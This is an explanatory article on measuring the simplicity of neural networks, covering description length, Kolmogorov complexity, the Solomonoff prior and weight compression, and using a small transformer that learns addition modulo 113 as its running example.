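# How to measure the simplicity of learned models: description length, Kolmogorov complexity and developer effort

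## What can be simple, and how length is counted in bits

A machine-learning model is a computer system whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted to fit examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers often want to know how simple a model is, partly because an overly complex model tends to fit chance patterns in its data, and partly because they don't fully agree on why very large models work well on new inputs. "Simple" can mean that a short program would do the same job, that the model's numbers compress well, that the model needed few examples, or that it took little developer effort (labour, code and design choices). One model can be simpler than another on one of these measures and less simple on a different one.

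Several of the measures are counted in bits and owe much to the minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under MDL, a statistician chooses the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of it, so the more people can compress the data, the more they have learned about it. Applying MDL to a neural network requires deciding what to describe and in which code. Different decisions give different numbers, which raises the questions of which measure suits which purpose and when the measures disagree about the same model.

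### A small network that learns to add

Addition modulo 113 is a convenient test case. It means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. With inputs from 0 to 112 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, few enough to list in full. Researchers have also worked out in detail how trained networks do it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on the task (the transformer is the type of network behind today's language models) and then reverse-engineered the result.

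A neural network is a long calculation made of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear steps. Its adjustable numbers are called weights. The layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues report imply about 227,000 weights. For each pair of inputs, their network outputs 113 probabilities, one per possible answer. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the right answers. The usual loss for this kind of problem is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

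Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest as test data. Researchers call good performance on such unseen examples generalisation, and good performance on the training examples does not guarantee it. The training pairs do not determine the other 8,940 or so answers, each of which could be any of 113 numbers. So 113 to the power 8,940 different tables agree with every training example, and only one of them is addition modulo 113.

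The network first settled on a wrong solution. It soon got all the training pairs right while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low, which is called overfitting. After around 10,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. By the end of training, the network represented each number as angles on a circle and added the angles with trigonometric identities. *Deep learning as program synthesis* stresses that memorised answers and trigonometry fit the training pairs about equally well, so the fit alone cannot explain the switch. The essay calls the trigonometric method simpler "in a sense", because a compact procedure replaces thousands of stored answers, but leaves open whether training favours simplicity.

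### Five things that people call simple

In that last remark, "simpler" refers to a method. People also apply the word to datasets, functions, training procedures and tasks, often without saying which they mean.

A dataset can be simple regardless of any model trained on it. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The dataset for modular addition is the list of 12,769 answers, or the part of it that the network trained on.

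A function pairs inputs with outputs, so addition modulo 113 is the same function whether a schoolchild, a lookup table or a transformer computes it. The standard measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) point out that this measure is hard to apply to neural networks, because assigning a length to the function a network computes is much less straightforward than counting a program's characters.

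The weights, or the program, are usually one of many ways to compute the function. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers solve modular addition with one of two algorithms, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes as "Clock" and "Pizza". Even a single algorithm can be implemented with very different numbers of weights. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a network with 3,216 weights to add modulo 67, then obtained perfect accuracy with a 20-weight construction that uses the same circular method. The count of 20 excludes the position of each number on the circle, which the researchers computed from a formula and built in, whereas the larger network had to learn the positions.

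The procedure that produced the weights is another separate object, consisting of the training code, the layout of the network, the settings, the random starting point and the data. It can be far shorter than the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games without any human games to learn from. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large. People who disagree about whether AlphaZero is simple may therefore agree on all the facts, because some are describing the procedure and others the weights.

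The last thing that can be simple is the task as people state it. "Add a and b modulo 113" is 22 characters long and is enough for a reader who knows English and some arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues' network started with neither and had to learn the task from about 3,830 worked examples, whose answers alone take about 26,000 bits to write down. The length of the instruction for the same function therefore depends heavily on what the recipient already knows.

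### Codes and code lengths

The description length of any of these objects is the number of bits needed to specify it exactly under a code fixed in advance. A code is an agreement between a sender and a receiver about which string of bits stands for which message. They have to agree before the sender looks at the data because, as Grünwald explains, somebody could otherwise invent a code in which the observed sequence is the single digit 1. A code chosen beforehand can shorten at most a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of all binary strings of a given length by more than k bits, so a random string has less than one chance in a million of shrinking by more than 20 bits.

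Suppose the sender reports the weather each day, using 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. The message 0110100 can only mean sun, rain, cloud, sun. It needs no commas because no codeword is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called prefix-free.

Short codewords are scarce in such a code. By using 0 for sun, the sender has given up every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half of all the possibilities. In general a codeword of length L uses up a share 2<sup>−L</sup> of what is available, and the shares cannot add up to more than one:

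$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$$

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths, as explained in the background material of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026).

Shares that add up to at most one behave like probabilities, and an outcome with share p gets a codeword of length log<sub>2</sub>(1/p). If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy, an eighth rainy and an eighth snowy, this rule gives lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, the same as in the weather code above. The average report then takes 1.75 bits, compared with 2 for a code that uses two bits for every kind of weather. No code has a lower average, because a shorter codeword for snow needs a larger share, which must come from weather that occurs at least as often. Grünwald gives the general result that if outcomes really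 follow a distribution P, the lengths log<sub>2</sub>(1/P) have the smallest average of any code.

log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) is usually not a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one bit, and a sender who encodes a long sequence as one message rounds up only once, so people who work with description lengths mostly ignore the difference. When M outcomes are equally likely, each takes log<sub>2</sub> M bits, or about 6.82 bits for each of the 113 possible answers of the addition task.

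### Better predictions, shorter messages

Since lengths come from probabilities, better predictions allow shorter messages. Take another of Grünwald's strings, again 10,000 digits long, in which about one digit in five is a 1. A predictor that assigns 0 and 1 equal probability at every step needs 10,000 bits. One that assigns 1 a probability of one fifth needs 2.32 bits for each 1 but only 0.32 bits for each 0, or about 7,200 bits in all. One that assigns 1 a probability of four fifths needs about 19,200 bits, nearly twice as many as copying out the string.

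Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four-letter text AIXI. The sender and receiver have identical copies of the predictor. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. A has probability 0.45, so the sender keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that stretch among the possible second letters in the same way and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the remaining stretch is the product of the predicted probabilities of all four letters. The sender transmits just enough binary digits to identify that stretch, seven in this case. The receiver uses the same predictor to repeat the divisions and recovers the text one letter at a time by finding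 which letter's stretch contains the transmitted number.

A wide stretch takes few digits to single out and a narrow one takes many. For a sequence x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> the length comes, to within a bit or two, to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})}$$

which is the loss from before, added up over the sequence. (Training software normally uses natural logarithms, so its figures need multiplying by 1.44 to become bits.) Developers who train a language model to predict the next piece of text are therefore training it to compress text, whether or not they ever use it that way. The link runs backwards as well. Delétang and colleagues turned gzip, an ordinary file compressor, into a predictor by treating any continuation that gzip could store in fewer bits as more probable, and had it fill in the missing halves of photographs. The results were very noisy.

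All this assumes that the receiver already has the predictor, which can be a huge assumption. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size. Gzip compressed the whole file to 32.3%. Including Llama 2's weights, at two bytes each, raised its figure to 1,408.9%, which is the right figure only if the receiver doesn't already have the model.

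### Three lengths for addition modulo 113

The addition task shows the same effect and is small enough that the arithmetic is easy to check. Here are three complete descriptions of the task, with the network rounded down to 200,000 weights.

| Description | Calculation | Bits | What the receiver has for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 12,769 × log<sub>2</sub> 113 | about 87,087 | the order of the pairs and the range of answers |
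| The expression `(a+b)%113` | 9 characters × 8 bits | 72 | the programming language |
| Trained network as stored | 200,000 weights × 32 bits | 6,400,000 | the network's layout and the software that runs it |

All three give the same answers. For the network, this follows from the test loss, since an accuracy of "nearly 100%" would still allow mistakes. Nanda and colleagues report a final test loss of 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. On any pair the network gets wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so a single error among the 8,940 test pairs would raise the average loss to about 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, more than 300 times the reported value. The network therefore made no errors. A receiver who already had the network could recover the entire table from a message of a bit or two, because its predictions leave almost nothing to correct.

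Yet as stored, the network is more than 70 times as long as the table it reproduces and almost 90,000 times as long as the expression. The storage format uses 32 bits for every weight, even those that do nothing, so this length is poor evidence that the network learned something more complicated than a lookup table. Shaw and colleagues note more generally that networks often compress to far below what their parameter counts suggest. The 6.4 million bits still matter to someone who has to fit the network into a device's memory, but the figure is close to useless for judging whether the network found a regularity.

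The other two lengths also depend on choices. The table lists only the answers because the sender and receiver both know the order of the pairs. Writing each pair next to its answer would triple the total to about 261,000 bits. The expression uses 8 bits per character because that is the usual ASCII format, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives as its everyday example of a fixed-length code. The expression's last three characters, the number 113, take 24 bits in this format. They would take 7 if the receiver knew the number was below 128, and about 14.6 in a simple code that Grünwald describes for whole numbers of any size.

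These differences are small compared with the effect of leaving the programming language out of the count. A receiver without software that can interpret `%` would need that software too, and sending it would take far more than 72 bits. For one small function, those extra bits would far outnumber the bits saved. A sender with thousands of functions to transmit would need to send the software only once.

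## Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program

To define Kolmogorov complexity, one settles the receiver's software in advance by choosing a single computer U for all objects, and looks for the shortest program that runs on it. U has to be universal, which means that for every other computer there is a program that makes U imitate it. Ordinary programming languages all qualify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

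$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

No valid program is the beginning of another, as with prefix-free codewords. The string x can be a dataset or a file of weights. For a function, K is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If x is the table of all 12,769 answers to the addition task and y is the expression `(a+b)%113`, K(x|y) is at most the length of a loop that evaluates y for each pair (a, b).

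### Changing the language

All these lengths depend on U, but only up to a point. Suppose V is another universal computer, and let i be an interpreter for V written for U. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then U prints x when it receives i followed by p. So K on U is at most K on V plus the length of i. The same argument works with the computers swapped, which gives the invariance theorem:

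$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter and is the same for every x. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, find the argument in a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, who called the prefix "translation instructions" from one machine to the other.

For short objects, the constant can determine which one counts as simpler. As an example, we can compare two small languages for writing functions of a and b, at 8 bits per character. Both have addition, subtraction, multiplication and a comparison `>` that gives 1 for true and 0 for false, but only one has the remainder operation `%`.

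| Function | Language with `%` | Language without `%` |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | `(a+b)%113`, 72 bits | `a+b-113*(a+b>112)`, 136 bits |
| a² + ab + b² | `a*a+a*b+b*b`, 88 bits | `a*a+a*b+b*b`, 88 bits |

Modular addition is the simpler of the two functions in only one of the languages. If the poorer language allows definitions, a sender can put a definition of `%` before any expression that needs it. With a 200-bit definition, a function's shortest description is at most 200 bits longer in the poorer language than in the richer one. This guarantee is useful for a million-bit object but almost useless for a 100-bit one.

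The ranking of whole numbers can change in the same way. The essay *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* uses a grammar with only the symbol 1, addition, multiplication and brackets. In this grammar, eleven takes 23 characters, but twelve takes only 19 because it can be written as three times four. The essay concludes that the choice of grammar is a matter of taste.

Andrei Kolmogorov, who published his definition in 1965, doubted that there was a non-arbitrary way to choose the machine. Bauwens and colleagues quote his guess that reasonable candidates would differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits", which is a small enough difference to ignore when measuring the text of *War and Peace*. Unreasonable candidates can differ by any amount. Somebody could build a machine that prints the weights of their favourite network when given the one-digit program 0, and runs every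 other program with an extra 1 at the start. That machine is still universal, but those weights have a complexity of one bit on it. As with codes, people have to agree on the machine before they look at the object.

### Most strings have no short program

The limit on how many strings a fixed code can shorten also applies to programs on every machine. Fewer than 2<sup>n−c</sup> programs are shorter than n − c bits, so such programs can output fewer than one in 2<sup>c</sup> of the n-bit strings.

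The same counting argument applies to the roughly 2<sup>60,972</sup> tables that fit Nanda and colleagues' training pairs. Fewer than one in a million of them has a program shorter than 60,952 bits. Addition modulo 113 is one of the rare exceptions, so a learner that picked at random among these tables would almost never find it or any other table with a short program.

Finzi and colleagues describe the gap n − K(x) as a test of whether a string of n digits came from fair coin tosses, because fair tosses would be very unlikely to produce a large gap. They add that 1001011100 is, in an objective sense, more random than 0101010101. That claim is hard to defend for strings this short, because changing the machine that runs the programs can easily change K by more than ten bits.

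### Why nobody can compute K

Searching for K(x) by running programs in order of length until one prints x can get stuck, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Running the programs side by side avoids this and finds shorter and shorter programs for x, but the searcher generally cannot tell whether an even shorter program that hasn't finished yet will eventually print x.

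No other method can compute K either. If a program of 10,000 bits could, we could extend it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The count above shows that such a string exists. The extra instructions might take a few thousand bits, so the whole program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out longer programs for K, because we can replace a million with a larger number, and writing down a larger number takes few extra bits.

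The argument rules out exact computation of K and also limits lower bounds on it. Bauwens and colleagues note that even an algorithm that gives correct lower bounds for only some strings can never give a bound above some fixed value.

Gregory Chaitin proved a corresponding limit for proofs. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a program to check whether a proof is valid. A program can therefore go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that establishes K(x) > N for some string x, and print that x. Its length is roughly that of the proof checker plus the few bits needed to write down N. If N is larger than this total and the system proves only true statements, the program can never find such a proof, because it would then print a string that no program of its length can print. Every such system therefore has a limit above which it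 cannot prove a lower bound on K for any string, although all but finitely many strings have a K above that limit. With axioms that take much less than a billion bits to write down, mathematicians can prove that most billion-bit files have no short program, but they can't prove it of any particular file.

Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the definition is worth having anyway, because it turns intuitions such as "the overwhelming majority of strings are patternless" into theorems.

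### Giving weight to every program

Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he published the basic ideas in a report in November 1960, and what people now call Kolmogorov complexity was an auxiliary concept in his work. Suppose that somebody writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each digit. A given program of length |p| comes up with probability 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, so the probability that the result prints x is

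$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

These probabilities sum to at most one over all strings, by the Kraft inequality. A prior is a set of weights a forecaster gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. The Solomonoff prior uses these program weights, which halve with each extra bit of program length. For prediction, the forecaster uses programs that can print indefinitely, discards those whose output contradicts the data so far, and averages the predictions of the rest by weight.

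Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, proves that this works well in principle. If a computable random process generates the data, the total expected error over an endless sequence stays below a limit that depends only on the weight assigned to that process. Giving every possible sequence equal weight would make prediction hopeless, as the no-free-lunch theorems state more generally.

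The sum m(x) includes every program that prints x, whereas K(x) depends only on the shortest. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022), Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, objects that this makes K the wrong measure of a function's simplicity. A programmer who writes code to draw a three-dimensional scene has to choose where to put the origin and which way the axes point. Any choice would do, and each gives a program of about the same length. The choices add to the length, but Soares doesn't think they make the function any more complicated. He proposes to measure a function f by summing over all the programs that compute it:

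$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\sum_{p \text{ computes } f} 2^{-|p|}}$$

Soares calls this alt-complexity. Two 17-bit programs count as much as one 16-bit program, and 256 programs of equal length count as much as one program that is 8 bits shorter. K and alt-complexity can rank functions differently. If f has a single 4-bit program and g has three 5-bit programs, f has the lower K, but g has the lower alt-complexity because its programs have a total weight of 3/32, against 2/32 for f. He thinks that physics supports his measure, because physicists must make many arbitrary choices to describe a system, and their predictions are the same whichever choices they make.

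### How far the two measures can differ

For strings, the answer is a constant. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin first proved in 1974, is

$$K(x) - c \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{m(x)} \;\le\; K(x)$$

where c again does not depend on x. The right-hand inequality holds because the shortest program is one of those in the sum. The other one is more surprising, because it means that a string with a great many long programs must also have a short one. Lang (2025), in *The Coding Theorem*, constructs it as follows.

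We can build a code by running all programs in parallel and keeping, for each string, a running total of the weights of the programs that have printed it so far. Whenever a string's total reaches a new power of a half, 2<sup>−k</sup>, we reserve an unused codeword of k + 1 bits for that string, so it gets shorter codewords as its total grows. The codewords for x take up at most a share m(x) of the codeword space, so by the Kraft inequality there are enough for every string. A receiver can decode a codeword by repeating the process until it assigns that codeword to a string. The shortest codeword for x is at most two bits longer than log<sub>2</sub>(1/m(x)), and the software that runs the process has a fixed length.

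Readers pointed this out to Soares, and one added that specialists had long known about his measure. He conceded the theorem in a note but kept his conclusion, because a difference limited to a constant can still be real. If the constant is 10 bits, the longer programs for some object could together have about a thousand times the weight of its shortest program.

Soares was writing about functions, though, and the proof doesn't work for them. The running totals require detecting when a program has produced x. A sorting function has infinitely many possible inputs, and no algorithm can check in general that a program handles all of them correctly. Lang therefore concludes in his introduction to Solomonoff induction that the readers were probably wrong to apply the theorem to functions, unless an entirely different proof works.

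Related results limit how large the difference could be. A program enumerates a set of whole numbers if it prints all the members in some order, possibly without ever stopping. Robert Solovay proved that if a random program enumerates a set with probability 2<sup>−H</sup>, then some program of about 3H bits enumerates it, ignoring terms that grow like log H. Vereshchagin, in *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets*, reduced 3H to 2H for finite sets, and Shekhovtsov and Zakharov (2023), in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, extended this to infinite sets. We can represent a function as a set of whole numbers by giving each input-output pair its own number, then compute the function by running a program that enumerates the set until the pair with the given input appears. So a function with an alt-complexity of 1,000 bits should have a program of not much more than 2,000 bits. It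 is unknown whether the difference ever gets that large.

The difference does grow without limit in a related case, where programs can print endless sequences and what matters is how those sequences begin. Péter Gács proved that the coding theorem fails in this case, but his lower bound on the difference grew extraordinarily slowly. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, replaced it with one that grows like the logarithm of a logarithm, which is still slow.

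None of this affects addition modulo 113. The function has 12,769 possible inputs, so it can be written as a finite table, which is a string, and the coding theorem applies. The same is true of any network that accepts inputs of limited size at a fixed precision, even if the table would be too large to write down. Soares's objection is strongest for idealised functions with unlimited inputs. For actual networks, the difference is at most a constant. However, the short program in the proof runs all other programs side by side, which would take impractically long, so a limit on running time could bring the difference back.

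Summing over programs also makes the choice of machine more important. Lang, who credits Cole Wyeth with the argument, considers hypotheses that are random processes and weights each by the chance that a random program describes it. Changing the universal machine can alter these weights by more than any constant factor, whereas it alters weights based on K by at most a constant factor.

### When the constant matters

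Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, questions the common practice of dismissing the choice of machine, even for K, because it changes the result only by a constant. He was examining claims by the researcher Evan Hubinger about which models training tends to produce, and Hubinger's notion of simplicity is close to K. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter, including in the argument he was examining. He suspects that many discussions assume what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is an objective property that the various measures all track imperfectly. He doesn't reject this view, but he doesn't want to assume it.

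The usual reply is that universal machines can simulate one another, so the lengths they give differ by at most a constant, and that choosing a language with little overhead keeps this constant small. This works when the two solutions being compared differ in length by tens of thousands of bits. But someone who argues that training will favour one solution because it is simpler has usually not measured either length, and the real difference might be 50 bits or 5,000. Under the Solomonoff prior, a shift of 100 bits changes the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>, so a constant of that size can reverse the conclusion.

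A stricter definition of the machine does not help much. Kolmogorov required only that the chosen machine's shortest programs be at most a constant longer than any other machine's. Solomonoff's stronger condition requires the machine to imitate any other when given the right prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both conditions allow exactly the same set of complexity functions. Which functions a network learns easily depends on its architecture and training procedure, not on a search through programs for U. An argument from K therefore also needs evidence that the same functions have short programs in the chosen language.

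### Upper bounds from compressors

In practice, people can find only upper bounds on K. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), and a compressed file together with its decompressor is such a program. For the gigabyte of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues compressed, gzip gives an upper bound of about 2.6 billion bits plus the length of the gzip software. Llama 2 compressed the same text to about 710 million bits, not counting its weights, but this figure is an upper bound only on the conditional complexity of the text given Llama 2.

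Such bounds can be useful for comparisons. In Aaronson's example, one could measure the similarity of two DNA sequences by comparing K of the pair with the sum of their separate complexities. A real compressor can stand in for K, and if the pair compresses to a much smaller size than the two sequences compressed separately, the sequences have something in common.

Failure to compress a file is much weaker evidence. Gzip cannot compress the first million binary digits of π, although a very short program can print them. So one network may have a higher K than another even if its weights compress to a smaller file.

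The upper bound for a single function can also fall a long way as people learn more about it. For addition modulo 113, the bound starts at the length of the network's stored weights. Running the network on every pair of inputs lowers it to the length of the table, and recognising the rule lowers it to the length of the expression plus an interpreter. Most networks have too many possible inputs to list and follow no rule that anyone has recognised, so the obvious way to lower the bound is to compress the weights.

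## Compressing the trained weights

A short file of weights is no use if the network it describes gets the answers wrong, so the cost of the mistakes has to count too. A two-part code includes both. The message first states a model M and then states the data D using that model:

$$L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

MDL minimises the sum of L(M), the length of the file that holds the network, and L(D|M), the network's total loss on the examples, in bits. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a lookup table gains nothing under this rule. It reduces L(D|M) to zero but makes L(M) as long as the data.

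The table for addition modulo 113 takes 87,087 bits. Nanda and colleagues' network needs almost no corrections, so nearly the whole message is L(M). With 200,000 weights, the file would have to use less than 0.44 bits per weight to be shorter than the table. Storing only the sign of each weight would take more than twice as many bits as the table. The file can be shorter only if it leaves out most of the weights or describes many of them at once.

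### From weights to a short file

The sender first decides how finely to record each weight. Weights between −1 and 1 in steps of 1/128 take 8 bits each, and halving the step adds one bit per weight. For the addition network that is 200,000 extra bits, which is more than the finer weights could ever save, because the whole table is shorter than that. With a large dataset, a small improvement on each example can save far more than 200,000 bits in total.

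A network usually needs far fewer than 32 bits per weight. In *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks with weights rounded to different precisions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks included ResNet20, an image network built from small reusable filters, and Tiny-ViT, a small transformer for images.

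| Bits per weight | ResNet20 accuracy | Tiny-ViT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.2% | 86.6% |
| 16 | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 74.2% |

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32 makes the file eight times shorter and barely reduces accuracy. At 2 bits, ResNet20 does little better than guessing.

The next step is pruning, which sets the least useful weights to zero. The file then has to record which weights remain. If 5% of the addition network's weights remained, their positions would take about 57,000 bits and their values another 80,000 at 8 bits each, which is still more than the table takes. At 1%, the total would be about 32,000 bits, and the network would take fewer bits than the table, provided it still gave the right answers.

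Factorising shortens the description of a whole layer at once. A layer's weights form a rectangular grid, and any such grid can be written as a sum of patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A grid of 512 by 128 has 65,536 entries, but each pattern takes only 640 numbers (512 plus 128). If the ten largest patterns approximate the grid well enough, 6,400 numbers replace the 65,536. The factorised version is longer than the original if it needs more than 102 patterns.

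The sender then rounds the remaining weights, which is called quantisation. The rounded values can be evenly spaced or come from a codebook, a short list of shared values. A codebook of 16 32-bit values takes 512 bits, and each weight then needs only a 4-bit index.

Rounded weights are rarely spread evenly over the available values, so entropy coding shortens the file further by giving common values short codewords. If 80% of the weights round to 0, 10% to 1 and 10% to −1, a good code needs 0.92 bits per weight, compared with 2 bits for a fixed-length code. Entropy coding is lossless, whereas pruning, factorising and rounding change the network and can raise L(D|M).

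Finally, the receiver needs software to decode the file, rebuild the layers and run the network. This software adds little to the message for a large model, but it can be most of the message for a tiny one. The 20-weight network that Pearce and colleagues constructed for addition modulo 67 takes 640 bits at 32 bits per weight, compared with about 27,200 bits for the table of answers. But the decoder must also contain the formula for the positions on the circle.

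The combined length of the compressed file and its decoder is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the rounded network, whose weights differ slightly from the trained ones. This bound can be far too high. For example, the addition network has a layer of 512 units, which can be reordered along with their weights without changing the function. A code that doesn't take advantage of this uses about 3,900 bits to specify the order.

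### Noisy weights and getting bits back

In *Keeping the Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp gave each weight its own precision. They added random noise to the weights during training and let the training procedure adjust the amount for each one. A weight can be stored with few digits if adding a lot of noise to it barely hurts the network's performance.

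Their formula for the cost uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of extra bits a sender needs when outcomes follow a distribution Q but the code was designed for a distribution P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_w Q(w) \log_2 \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For Grünwald's string of 10,000 digits, in which one digit in five is a 1, a code designed for a fair coin took 10,000 bits instead of about 7,200, so the KL divergence is 0.28 bits per digit.

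For a network, P is the prior, a distribution that the sender and receiver agree on before training, such as a bell curve around zero. Q is the posterior, a bell curve around the trained value of the weight, with a width equal to the noise. The sender draws a value w at random from Q and encodes it with the code for P, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/P(w)) bits. This seems to use more bits than necessary, because many of the digits of w are random and don't help the network.

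The bits-back argument shows that those digits needn't be wasted. The sender needs random bits to draw w, and can take them from another message the receiver wants, such as a compressed file. Drawing w uses log<sub>2</sub>(1/Q(w)) bits of that file. The receiver decodes w, uses it to decode the data, and then runs the same training procedure on the data to find Q. From w and Q, the receiver can work out which bits the sender used, so that part of the file doesn't have to be sent separately. The net length of the weight is the length of its code minus the number of bits recovered. The number of digits in w cancels out of this difference, which averages KL(Q‖P).

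If P has a standard deviation of 1 and Q is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight takes about 2.8 bits to describe. Reducing the noise to 0.01 raises this to about 6.1 bits. A weight that works just as well with Q equal to P takes no bits, so unused weights no longer make a network look complicated. The full two-part length is the sum of the KL divergences plus the average loss of the noisy network, and Hinton and van Camp trained their network to minimise this total length.

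Bits-back coding saves bits only if the sender has other data to send and the receiver can repeat the training exactly. Most people who use the KL divergence formula never send anything and treat the result as a measure of how much information the weights contain.

### Complexity during grokking

Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its training pairs long before it learned to add, a delay that researchers call grokking. DeMoss and colleagues studied how the complexity of the weights changes during this delay. They trained small transformers on addition, multiplication, subtraction and division, all modulo 113. Their addition network is about the same size as Nanda and colleagues' and was trained on 20% of the pairs.

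Compressing the raw weights revealed almost nothing. The size of the file that bzip2, an ordinary compressor, produced stayed nearly flat throughout training, because random digits left over from the starting point and from training itself take up most of it. DeMoss and colleagues therefore searched for the simplest set of weights with nearly the same loss:

1. Factorise each layer, keeping only the largest patterns.
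2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Check that the loss on the training data has changed by less than a fixed tolerance, and reject the attempt if it hasn't stayed within it.
4. Compress the result with bzip2 and record the size.

An automatic search repeats these steps with different cut-offs and grid spacings and keeps the smallest file. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those compressed with bzip2 alone.

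With this measure, complexity rose while the networks memorised their training examples, then fell from its peak as test accuracy approached 100%. This happened on all four tasks in networks trained with regularisation, which favours simpler weights. Without regularisation, complexity rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

The pattern depends partly on the compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, without factorising them, the files were about twice as large. For addition and subtraction, the rise and fall no longer appeared in networks regularised only with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

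The reported complexity also depends on the tolerance, which was 1 in the main experiments. If that refers to the usual average loss per example, a network that gave every correct answer a probability close to 1 could pass the check after compression with probabilities of about 0.37. The reported complexity would then be that of a noticeably worse network than the original.

The study is good evidence that the weights become more compressible as the network generalises, but weaker evidence that this causes the generalisation. The researchers' regulariser penalises layers that need many patterns, and their compressor works partly by exploiting layers that need few, so some fall in measured complexity was to be expected.

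If the 30- to 40-fold saving applies to the addition network and bzip2 alone barely shrinks it, the network's 6.4 million bits compress to roughly 160,000 to 210,000. That is about twice the length of the table of answers, for a function that nine characters of code can express. The method can detect that the network has become simpler, but the compressed network is still far longer than the shortest description.

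### Estimating complexity from tiny programs

One can also try to estimate the weights' Kolmogorov complexity, K, without compressing them, by using the coding theorem. According to this theorem, a string that many random programs print must have a short program. Researchers have run more than 26 trillion very small Turing machines (simple idealised computers) and counted how often each output appeared. The logarithm of one over an output's frequency estimates its K. The resulting tables cover only tiny objects, such as 4-by-4 grids of zeros and ones.

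For larger objects, the block decomposition method (BDM) cuts the object into blocks and looks them up in the table. For each distinct block, it adds the table value and the logarithm of the number of times the block occurs. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) introduces QuBD, which applies BDM to real networks. QuBD rounds each weight to 8 bits and splits the bits into eight planes. The first plane contains the top bit of every weight, the second contains the next bit, and so on. For example, the 4-bit weights 4 and 13 are 0100 and 1101 in binary, so the top plane is 01 and the next is 11. QuBD applies BDM to each plane and adds the results. The researchers report the sum as a percentage of the value for random weights.

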